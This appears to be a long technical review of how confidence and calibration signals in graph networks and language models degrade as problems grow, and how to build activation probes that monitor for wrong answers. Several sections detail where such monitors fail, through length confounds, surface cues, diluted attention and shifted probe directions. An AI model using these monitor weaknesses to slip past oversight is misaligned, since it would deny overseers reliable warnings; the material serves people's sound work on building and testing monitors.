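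Fitting a temperature with new labels worked, which supports the idea that a single number can correct calibration across a whole graph. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because this temperature was fitted to the labels rather than calculated from the same-class share or the noise. Bahi compared predicted and measured temperatures only on artificial graphs.

Calibration on larger graphs is easier to measure with mazes or generated street maps than with amazon-ratings, because a program can compute the right answers. The tester can then fit a temperature at each size and see how it changes. A temperature that rises steadily with size is a sign of growing overconfidence.

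But with two classes, using a single temperature for all nodes can't change how the network's answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC for finding wrong answers stays the same. Bahi also tried giving each node its own temperature, based on measures such as how easily its answer changed when the features changed. In a test where only half the nodes had noisier features, this improved the ranking of wrong answers only slightly, and information about the graph's structure added nothing beyond what was already in the logits.

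### What the linear model leaves out

The derivation assumes that every node has many neighbours, the same number of them, and the same chance that each belongs to its own class. Real graphs vary in all three. A junction at the edge of a street map may have two neighbours, while one in the centre has five. In the averaging network, κ is proportional to the number of neighbours, so the answer for the central junction should have a slope two and a half times as high. A single temperature for the whole graph is therefore a compromise, even if nothing has shifted. A tester can count neighbours without labels and so could correct for this part of the problem, but not for unknown differences in the mix of classes.

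The network in the derivation also has one layer of averaging and no non-linear units, so it cannot learn a shortcut, lose track of a position or confuse two places whose internal directions overlap. Bahi expects the formulas to hold only qualitatively for deep networks. The formulas do not cover whole-graph tasks, where the readout introduces its own dependence on size, and those are the tasks in which GraphUniverse found the clearest failure on larger graphs.

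## Asking a language model how sure it is as problems grow

Many people who use a large language model see only its text, and perhaps the probabilities of the tokens it chose. They can estimate its confidence from those probabilities, from the model's own statement of how sure it is, or from how often its answers to the same question agree.

### How to collect each signal, and how it misleads

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as answers get longer. At 98% per token, a 40-token answer has a probability of 45% and an 80-token answer has 20%, even if both are equally likely to be right. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) corrects for this by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities. But an average can hide one doubtful step. If 39 tokens have a probability of 99.9% and one has 50%, the product is 48%,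 while the average corresponds to 98% per token. Reading only the probabilities of the five colours would be better in the ball puzzle.

The same paper also subtracts the log-probability the model assigns to the same answer when the input is empty. This could expose a model that has drifted to a constant output. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% with or without a question, the two log-probabilities cancel and the corrected score is zero.

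Two other problems are harder to correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that several strings can express the same answer and split its probability between them, so the probability of any one string understates the model's confidence. Written reasoning can make confidence look too high. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", it is almost certain to write C as its final answer, however doubtful the earlier steps were, so the token probability mostly measures whether the model will copy its own conclusion.

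A tester collects stated confidence by asking for a number or a phrase after the answer. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. *Confidence Composition* asks for a rating three times and averages the results. The stated confidence is itself generated text, and it may not match the probabilities that produce the answers. Hu and colleagues describe models that correctly state that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, but don't produce heads at that rate when asked to simulate it.

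The third signal is the share of runs that give the most common answer. To measure it, the tester runs the same question several times with some randomness and groups answers that mean the same thing. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one. Like a deep ensemble, this method can't detect a mistake that every run makes.

### Confidence that falls, but not far enough

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, built a test called LifeEval that changes the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. A model receives a person's sex and an age that the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability,

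*p* = Σ *Sᵢqᵢ*, summed over ages *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

where *k* is the guess, *r* is the permitted error, *Sᵢ* is the chance of living to age *i*, and *qᵢ* is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it.

Averaged over eleven models from 2024 and 2025, stated confidence fell from 80.5% when the guess could be 20 years off to 34.2% when it had to be within one year. The actual probability of being right fell much further, from 92.0% to 9.6%. The models were underconfident on the easiest questions and badly overconfident on the hardest.

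For an alarm, the size of the fall may matter more than the remaining gap, and it varied widely between models.

| LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average real probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

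The fourth row gives a regression slope, with difficulty measured as one minus the best achievable probability. If a model's guesses are close to the best ones, a slope of 0 means that its confidence falls as fast as its chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means that its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope was 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose average confidence was 79.8%. An alarm based on stated confidence could therefore be useful with DeepSeek-R1 but would be nearly useless with Claude Haiku 3.

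LifeEval is a favourable test in one respect, because the question states the permitted error, and it is obvious that answering to within one year is harder than to within twenty. The uncertainty is also about the world, so correct calculation would not remove it. By contrast, a model that loses track of forty ball swaps has made a mistake in a problem with a definite answer, and the question gives no clue to where the mistake occurred.

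Across LifeEval and five other question sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, but most were underconfident on science trivia. Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two measures had similar calibration errors, but the token probabilities tended to be higher.

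Some models hardly vary their stated confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and task. Larger models had lower calibration errors only because their accuracy rose towards that level. A good calibration score on familiar problems therefore doesn't show that confidence will drop on harder ones.

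Longer reasoning does not reliably make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. Raising the reasoning effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but did not consistently make them contain the true value more often. This need not contradict the LifeEval results, which compare reasoning models with chat models, because those models differ in more than how long they reason.

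Confidence can also fall too slowly within a single task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that software agents halfway through a long task stated an average confidence of 77%, though only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, their average confidence had dropped to 65%. The calibration error was 0.46 at the halfway point and 0.34 at the end. Both values equal the difference between average confidence and the success rate, so nearly all of the error was overconfidence.

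### Longer chains of inference

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) ran the experiment closest to a size shift. Their program, *DERELAB*, generates reasoning problems as graphs. In one type of problem, categories with invented names form a tree, and each category inherits properties from the one above unless something blocks them. The model reads new facts one at a time and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to a question such as whether an object has a certain property. Each response comes with a probability for each option, and an exact procedure computes the right answer.

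Sadhu and colleagues counted the steps in the tree between each relevant new fact and the question, and compared distances of up to two steps with longer ones. They used the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the actual outcomes. A lower score is better.

| Model | Change in probability of the right answer per extra step | Change in Brier score, easy trees | Change in Brier score, hard trees |
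|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −6.1 points | −0.028 | +0.157 |
| Gemma-4-12B | −6.4 points | −0.032 | +0.146 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.9 points | +0.112 | +0.131 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.6 points (not significant) | +0.068 | −0.005 |
| GPT-5.1 | +2.9 points (not significant) | −0.031 | −0.170 |

On hard trees, Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 0.044 on short chains to 0.201 on long ones, while on easy trees it stayed near zero at both lengths. A tester who started from short, easy problems and changed either the length or the difficulty, but not both, would have missed this failure, because it appeared only on long chains with hard trees. After testing single changes, it's worth testing combinations too.

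The Brier score can rise because a model became overconfident or because it became less certain while staying well calibrated, so a higher score doesn't show which happened. In the simplest version of the score, with two outcomes, a model that is right 72% of the time and always gives 72% confidence is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.20.

A fall in the right answer's probability is also ambiguous, and a monitor can't measure it without knowing which answer is right. Suppose that probability drops from 90% to 30% on a question with three options. If the other two options get 35% each, the model's highest probability is now low, which can trigger an alarm. If one wrong option gets 69%, the warning is weaker, and if the right answer's probability then falls to 3%, the model could be 96% confident in a wrong answer.

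Another part of DERELAB suggests a check that uses no probabilities. In problems about general rules with exceptions, the model had to say whether its conclusion still held after a new fact, and then whether the fact strengthened or weakened it. When a new fact overturned a conclusion that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening 95.4% of the time but gave the right revised conclusion only 20.3% of the time. Under the rules of these problems, a fact that weakens a conclusion changes the answer, so a program could flag a contradiction whenever the model labels a fact as weakening but still answers "yes". But when the question about the fact's effect came first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on it fell from 97.0% to 26.4%.

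A model's performance on one kind of problem may reveal little about its performance on another. GPT-5.1's probabilities improved on long chains in the hard trees, but in the problems with exceptions it correctly gave up an accepted conclusion only 3.5% of the time.

None of these experiments measures confidence as a grid, graph or sequence grows in steps with everything else fixed. DERELAB's hard trees differ from its easy ones in several ways, including depth and the number of distractions. StateBench tested recent proprietary models on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens but recorded only accuracy. So there is little direct evidence about whether a language model's confidence falls as a maze or a list of moves grows.

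A tester could fill this gap for a particular model by collecting all three signals on the same ball puzzles at 5, 10, 20 and 40 swaps and seeing which, if any, falls first.

### How training on checkable answers affects confidence

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer receives the same reward whether the model was 51% or 99% confident in it.

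Training a model to answer correctly can raise its confidence much faster than its accuracy. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart, and A is the right answer to 60% of them and B to the rest. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, its probabilities are calibrated, and it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time, so training favors always answering A. Accuracy rises by only 8 points, while the probability the model gives A rises from 60% to 100%. Repeated answers would then always agree, so neither their agreement nor the token probabilities would show that the model is wrong 40% of the time.

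Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument formally in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. An optimal policy under this reward puts no probability on wrong responses. They claim further that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response, but any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. They add that the policy's certainty carries over to nearby inputs, where the same response may be wrong.

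When Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics problems in this way, its average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The effect on calibration was mixed. Averaged over five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. A second measure, which covers only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (Under its printed formula, this measure could never exceed the ECE, so it is probably an average over those groups alone.) For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. So the training made token probabilities more overconfident where they were already too high, but the results don't show the same for stated confidence.

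An obvious remedy is to add a penalty for bad calibration to the reward. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this sets up a conflict in an overconfident model: the change to its weights that most improves accuracy works against the one that improves calibration. Their own method, DCPO, separates the two:

1. The model writes its solution, then a marker, then a number for its confidence.
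2. The solution's tokens earn a reward only for a right answer.
3. The confidence number earns a reward for being close to a target. The target mixes the result of this attempt with the share of right answers among all eight attempts at the problem.
4. Each reward adjusts the probabilities of its own tokens only.

If five of the eight attempts are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.81 after a right attempt and 0.31 after a wrong one.

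The table compares stated confidence on MATH-500, a fairly easy test for this model, and on the much harder problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. RLCR is an earlier method that puts the calibration penalty into the main reward.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8% | 0.115 | 18.3% | 0.665 | 0.612 |
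| Reward for right answers only | 88.0% | 0.105 | 28.3% | 0.593 | 0.568 |
| RLCR | 90.2% | 0.051 | 24.1% | 0.134 | 0.621 |
| DCPO | 90.2% | 0.049 | 28.3% | 0.130 | 0.951 |

We can also estimate roughly from these figures how far confidence fell on the harder test. After ordinary training, nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, so average confidence must have been about 98% on MATH-500 and 88% on AIME, a drop of about 10 points, while accuracy fell by 60. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so after DCPO it was at least 85% on MATH-500 and at most 41% on AIME.

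That and the AUROC of 0.951 are good evidence that stated confidence can become a useful warning on harder problems. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, and Ma and colleagues tested only one model, on mathematics and code. They did not test whether its confidence would still fall on problems much longer than those in training.

### When repeated answers agree

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently 18 recent models answer questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an object through a few moves. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model tried every question six times.

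To estimate the chance that four tries at a question are all right, they counted how many of the possible sets of four from the six tries contain no error. If five of the six tries are right, single-try accuracy is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets contain no error, so the chance is 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all sixteen tries are right.

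| Model | One try | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right | All sixteen tries in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

If errors were independent, a model with 91.2% accuracy on one try would get all sixteen tries right only 23% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 63.0% of the time because its failures were concentrated on certain questions. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made earlier models fail, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary questions.

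Repeating a question can expose an occasional error, but it may miss one that the model makes every time. Out of every 1,000 questions, GPT-6.2 Astra would fail about 25 at least once in four tries, and would fail about 21 of those all four times. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures are 474 and 164. If a model gives a different wrong answer each time, such as counting the mugs as three, then five, then six, the disagreement still gives a warning. The scores don't show whether the wrong answers matched.

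Some errors are likely to recur when the question is asked again. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Asking a different model may not help either. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few problems.

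Asking close variants of a question can expose errors that repeating the same question misses. For the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of their four questions. But the correct answers to the variants in this test can differ, so a user can't find errors just by comparing the model's answers. The user needs variants whose correct answers are related in a known way.

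In the ball puzzle, a program could exchange two people's names throughout the problem, exchange them back in the model's answer, and compare the result with the original answer. A mismatch proves that at least one answer is wrong. This check could catch a mistake tied to a particular name, but not one the model makes whatever the people are called, such as leaving out the last swap in every long sequence.

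Models sometimes express doubt without being asked. Kelly and colleagues used another language model to label wrong answers, and it labelled 39% of those from Anthropic's models as hedging or offering alternatives, compared with 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They did not label right answers, so these rates can't show whether the models hedge more often when they are wrong.

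## Building a monitor that reads internal activations

A monitor can also use a probe on the model's activations, if that catches wrong answers that simpler checks miss. Building one takes six steps:

1. Choose what the probe should predict.
2. Run the model on many inputs and save its activations.
3. Split the inputs by problem and by size.
4. Choose a layer.
5. Fit the probe.
6. Compare it with input length alone and with output confidence alone.

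### Choosing what to predict

A probe can predict a fact about the state, such as who holds the red ball. It can also predict whether the input contains an error, or whether the final answer will be wrong. An exact simulator can supply labels for all three, but a probe that predicts one well may be useless for another.

Cao and colleagues fitted two kinds of probe to the same layer of Othello-GPT. The first decodes what is on each square and is right about 99% of the time, but a separate program would have to check the decoded board for contradictions to raise an alarm. The second classifies whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. Its score can trigger an alarm directly, but it was trained only on the kinds of violation the researchers planted.

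A probe's accuracy also depends on what it is trained to detect. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, probes for the digit in each Sudoku cell were right at most 80% of the time, while probes for whether a digit was already present in a row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers.

A probe that detects wrong answers has to be trained and tested on both right and wrong ones. The ball-swapping transformer always got the whole arrangement right at 2 to 10 swaps and never at 20 to 40, so a tester can't use either range to train or test the probe. Between 11 and 19 swaps it was sometimes right, so a tester could fit the probe on the shorter sequences in that range and test it on the longer ones.

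### Saving activations and splitting the inputs

A monitor usually saves the residual stream at every layer for the last token before the answer. It can instead average over all tokens, but one revealing token then counts for less as the input grows. Saving all of a probe's scores as well as its top reading is useful because Beckmann and colleagues found that a weak position signal preceded many of TaxiGPT's failures.

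Someone building a monitor can easily save activations from the wrong token position. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports that its stored positions did not account for the padding that makes inputs in a batch equally long, so for about half of the solutions, the vector meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. Printing the token at each saved position would reveal such a mistake.

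All versions of a problem should be on the same side of the train/validation split, or the probe can score well by recognising problems. When the same study split its data by solution instead of by problem, 97.6% of the validation solutions shared a problem with a training solution. This leakage can distort a detailed finding while barely changing the overall score. For the smaller model, the AUROC only went from 0.814 to 0.817, but the measured difference between two types of failure rose from 0.037 to 0.085.

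*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) offers a good design for the split by size. Its task is to keep track of open brackets. The researchers fitted probes on sequences of 10 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 2,560, with at most five brackets open at once in both cases. In a separate test, they kept the sequences short but allowed ten open brackets, which enlarges the state instead of the input. They refitted the probes for that test because a probe built for five brackets has no output for a sixth.

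### Choosing a layer and fitting the probe

The tester fits a probe at every layer and picks the best one using data kept apart from the final test. Otherwise the best of thirty or more layers will look good partly by chance. The reasoning-failure study chose the layer using the middle steps of solutions, within groups of similar difficulty, because early steps mostly reveal how hard the problem is and the last step may reveal the answer. Performance peaked at layer 23 in both models but was similar across a broad range of layers, so the exact layer mattered little.

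The best layer to read on short inputs may not be the best on long ones. In a model that combines stretches of moves layer by layer, a longer sequence needs more layers, so the complete state becomes readable at a later layer.

A linear probe is the natural starting point. After rescaling each component of the activation vector **a**, logistic regression calculates

probability = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

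where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights **w** pick a direction in activation space, and *b* fixes where along that direction the probe switches from "no" to "yes". Larger inputs can upset either one.

### Comparing the probe with length and confidence

Models fail more often on longer inputs, so a probe can seem to detect failures when it only detects length. Suppose a model fails on 5 of 100 short inputs and 60 of 100 long ones, and a probe's score depends only on whether the input is long. The probe's AUROC is 0.81 across all inputs, but 0.5, which is chance level, among inputs of the same length.

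*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) compares a probe of the model's activations with a baseline that uses only prompt length. Before the model had written any of a program, the probe predicted whether it would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the baseline. The study also removed from each activation the part that a linear function of prompt length could predict. This leaves any nonlinear relation with length in place, so calculating the AUROC separately within narrow ranges of length is a stricter check.

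To test whether the probe adds information beyond length and output confidence, a tester can fit one classifier to those two measures, fit another to the same measures plus the probe's score, and compare the classifiers on new problems. It helps to decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the extra work. The reasoning-failure study required an AUROC at least 0.05 higher than the best method's without activations.

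### Detecting a planted error without predicting the outcome

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) show in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* that detecting an error can be very different from predicting a wrong answer. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and turned them into 1,400 traces, each containing a problem and worked answers to its earlier steps. In 900 traces, they planted an error in one step and continued from the wrong value. The five types of error were a value one too high, the wrong operation, the wrong unit, a value ten times too large, and a percentage subtracted from 100.

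They tested five model variants, counting Qwen3-4B with and without written reasoning as two. At every layer, they fitted a linear probe to distinguish corrupted traces from correct ones. They then checked whether the same probe scored corrupted traces higher when those traces led to a failure. A wrong final answer counted as a failure only if the model had answered correctly without the planted error. All the figures in the table are AUROCs.

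| Model | Probe: detecting the error | Best output signal: detecting the error | Probe: predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probe detected errors very well but could not predict failures. This makes sense because it was trained to give corrupted traces high scores, and the small differences among those scores need not depend on whether the model later recovers. Goel and colleagues also tested whether a score that stayed high over several steps predicted failure better than a single peak, but neither predicted it.

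But they report no probe trained on the failures themselves, so the result doesn't show that the activations lack information about them. There were also few failures to predict, because the standard models answered only 23% to 31% of the uncorrupted problems correctly, and a planted error could cause a failure only on those. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B without reasoning fell from 29.1% to 27.9%, a net loss of about three answers in 258.

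The output signals were weak. One of them, entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For the two standard models with published figures, the highest entropy in an answer had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for both errors and failures. A signal with the same value on every trace would give that result, so a recording fault is possible. With reasoning switched on, the AUROC for errors was 0.308, so an alarm for high entropy would have flagged mostly correct traces.

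Stated confidence did no better. When the researchers asked the models to score their confidence, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers with low scores were wrong about as often as those with high ones. The standard models never hedged unless asked.

When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy barely changed, but the model's share of correct answers on corrupted traces fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. Its share on uncorrupted problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%, so the planted errors were not the only cause. The reasoning answers averaged only 90 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, and a length limit may have cut some of them off.

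### Could the probe have used surface cues?

Planted errors change the text as well as the arithmetic. A value ten times too large adds a digit, and a wrong unit adds a word, so a probe might detect these changes rather than the wrong arithmetic. Goel and colleagues ran two controls. When they kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the split, the AUROC changed by at most 0.003. When they trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC was always above 0.91. The hardest type to detect was usually a value that was one too high, which changes the text least.

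Another of their results suggests that surface cues still matter a great deal. A probe that read the average of all token vectors at layer 0 reached about 0.91 on Qwen2.5-3B. Layer 0 holds the token vectors before attention or any other processing, so their average shows roughly which tokens the prompt contained but not how they fit together. The paper attributes the result to tokens that come after the corruption has been processed, but no processing has happened at layer 0.

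At the last token, the layer-0 probe scored exactly 0.5, probably because every prompt ended with the same token. A fairer baseline for the later layers is therefore 0.91. They improve on it, but by much less than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

A puzzle with a simulator allows a better control. In the ball puzzle, a tester could take a correct intermediate arrangement from one problem and put it in another where it is wrong. Over many problems, each arrangement would be right as often as wrong, so only comparing it with the swaps would reveal the error.

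The larger limitation for size shift is that Goel and colleagues planted errors in short inputs and did not test larger ones. A planted error contradicts the rest of the prompt, which gives the model something to detect. If a model loses track of a sequence of forty swaps, its input contains no such contradiction.

### What to do when the probe detects an error

Goel and colleagues also tried three automatic responses to the probe's alarm:

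- *Reprompt* adds an instruction to recheck the work.
- *Replace prior* has the model redo the previous step and continue from the new result.
- *Branch and pick* samples four versions of the next step and keeps the one whose activations look least corrupted to the probe.

The table totals the results for 65 corrupted traces on Qwen2.5-3B. A rescued answer changed from wrong to right, and a broken answer changed from right to wrong.

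| Response | Rescued | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace prior | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Branch and pick | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Replacing the previous step had the largest net gain but broke almost as many answers as it rescued. It worked well on wrong units (7 rescued, 1 broken) and badly on percentage errors (2 rescued, 4 broken). Branch and pick rarely helped or did harm, though on Llama-3.1-8B it rescued four answers and broke none. Goel and colleagues estimate that it takes about ten times as much compute to run. They suggest choosing the response by type of error, which would need a second probe to identify the type. The groups of 9 to 16 traces are too small to show that this would work.

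The alarm went off on 96% to 100% of corrupted traces. After the previous step was replaced, it went off on only 32% to 39%, but there was no matching rise in correct answers, so a falling alarm rate is not evidence that a repair has worked. The planted error was probably not the main reason for most of the wrong answers, which fits the models' poor results on uncorrupted problems.

### Probes trained on final correctness

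The reasoning-failure study trained its main probe directly on whether the final answer was right. The study used 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which got about 80% and 83% right. On new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, and its calibration error was only 0.014 for Qwen3-4B and 0.024 for Qwen3-8B.

To see which failures the probe missed, the researchers went back to intermediate steps of each wrong attempt and let the model continue from there, usually 8 or 16 times per step. Let *V*ₜ be the share of continuations from step *t* that reach the right answer. The best share available from that step onward is

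*V*\*ₜ = max of *V*ᵤ over all *u* ≥ *t*

An attempt counts as lost from the first step at which *V*\*ₜ is 0.1 or less. In a *capability gap*, the attempt is lost before the model writes anything. In a *derailed* attempt (which the study calls a PIT), it is lost at some later step. A *near miss* ends in a wrong answer but is never lost. The probe misses a failure if it gives a wrong attempt at least a 50% chance of being right.

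| Type of wrong attempt | Share of wrong attempts, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Derailed | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The probe missed about 78% of the larger model's wrong answers, even though it was well calibrated. Most attempts succeed, so a calibrated probe seldom puts the chance of success below 50%. A cutoff above 50% would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

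The probe also does best on near misses, which another continuation might have fixed anyway, and worst on derailed attempts, which are beyond saving. Length, difficulty and similar factors explain part of this gap. After the researchers controlled for them, the gap was 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller one.

This weakness comes from the probe, not the activations. A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, read the same layers and reversed the order. For the larger model, the main probe scored a derailed attempt above a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal.

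### How much length and other visible features explain

A classifier given only eleven features of the written text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The probe scored about 0.04 higher, a statistically significant difference but smaller than the 0.05 margin the study had set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features also raised AUROC by about 0.04 over the text features alone.

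When the researchers removed the influence of length, difficulty and three other variables from the probe's score, its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 and 0.72. These variables account for a little over a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The researchers did not remove the influence of length by itself, so its share is unknown.

Length explains much more when the task is to find the step at which an attempt derailed. A simple rule, always guessing the step a fixed fraction of the way through the attempt, came within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for this task did so 46.3% of the time and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes gave an improvement of 2.6 points under one version of the training and no clear improvement under the other. The wrongly saved positions and noisy labels may have reduced the probes' accuracy.

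The main probe's score also dropped at the derailing step, but mostly because that step tends to come late. For the larger model, the predicted chance of success was 3.5 percentage points lower there than at other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in similar positions. A monitor based on sudden drops would therefore have very little signal to detect.

### Confident factual errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95% on factual questions. An alarm for low confidence would miss these answers. Instruction-tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many of them as the same models did before tuning.

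To look for earlier signs, they used the *logit lens*, which, unlike a probe, needs no training. It takes the residual stream after a middle layer and applies the model's final normalization and output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. The result is the token the model would favour at that point.

Confident right and wrong answers looked much the same inside the model. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the eventual answer took a permanent lead at layer 27.3 on average when it was right and layer 28.4 when it was wrong. In both cases, the gap between the two highest scores stayed near zero for most of the network, then grew sharply in the last few layers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the internal representations gave "no early warning signal".

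Their appendix qualifies this. They trained linear probes on 4,000 confident answers, half of them wrong, from three versions of Mistral-7B. The probes' AUROC was 0.73–0.74 at layer 8 and rose to 0.80–0.82 at layer 31. So the activations contained a warning well before the last layers, but the lens could not show it because it reveals only which token a layer favours. A trained probe can use any direction that correlates with mistakes.

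Signals from the output did less well than the probes. The best signal was the entropy of the final probabilities, which reached 0.69 on Mistral-7B and 0.73 on Qwen3-8B. Agreement among ten repeated answers was close to guessing, at 0.54 and 0.52, because the models usually repeated the same false answer. This comparison is approximate because the probes and the output signals were tested on different tuned versions of Mistral-7B.

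The probes may also have learned which questions are hard. Models make more mistakes about obscure people and places, and a probe could respond to an obscure name without detecting anything about the answer. Training a classifier on only the questions would test this. The signal would still be useful for a monitor, but a tester could get it without reading activations.

### Do the three studies conflict?

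These three methods mostly measure different things. Goel and colleagues' probe detects an error that is already in the prompt. The reasoning-failure probe estimates whether the final answer will be right. The logit lens shows the layer at which an answer becomes the model's top prediction. A model's activations can therefore contain clear evidence of a bad input and moderate evidence about whether its answer will be right, while the logit lens shows no visible difference in how the answer emerges.

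Goel and colleagues' score predicted failures no better than guessing, while probes in the other two studies reached 0.73 to 0.82 for wrong answers. The most likely reason is that only the probes were trained on right and wrong answers. To check this, someone could train a probe on the failures in the arithmetic traces, using problems that the models usually solve so that there are enough failures to learn from.

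The moderate figures are the relevant ones for someone building a monitor. A detection score near 1.0 for planted errors does not indicate how many wrong answers the monitor will catch, and even a probe trained on wrong answers may add little to what is already clear from the text. None of the three studies varied input size while holding the rest of the task fixed, so none shows how well its probe would work when input size changes.

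### How a probe fails on unfamiliar inputs

A probe is a small model with its own training data, and it can fail on new inputs while the model it monitors is working normally. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, repeating this for each dataset. The best design had an average AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. The paper also measured accuracy at a fixed cutoff of 0.5, because someone who installs a probe in a new setting usually has no labels for choosing a better cutoff.

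*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for correctness also got worse on new tasks, especially when the model's answers were long. But new linear probes trained on each task still worked, so the information was still present. The direction the old probe had learned just no longer matched it as well.

A probe can also fail on long inputs because of how it combines tokens. If it uses attention, that attention can be diluted just as it can in the model's own attention heads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that training an attention probe on long inputs reduced its error to 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A redesigned probe trained only on short inputs had an error of 2.53%. Another design in the paper averages over neighbouring tokens and takes the maximum of those averages, so a suspicious passage should count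 as much in a long input as in a short one.

The Sudoku transformer shows that a failing probe can be misleading. The researchers fitted 243 probes, one for each combination of a digit with a row, column or box, to detect whether the digit was already there. They fitted the probes at the end of the clues, when much of the grid was still empty, then applied them unchanged as the model filled in the rest. The share of exact matches, which require a whole group of probes to be right at once, fell towards zero, but the AUROC for layers 4 to 7 stayed at about 1.0 throughout.

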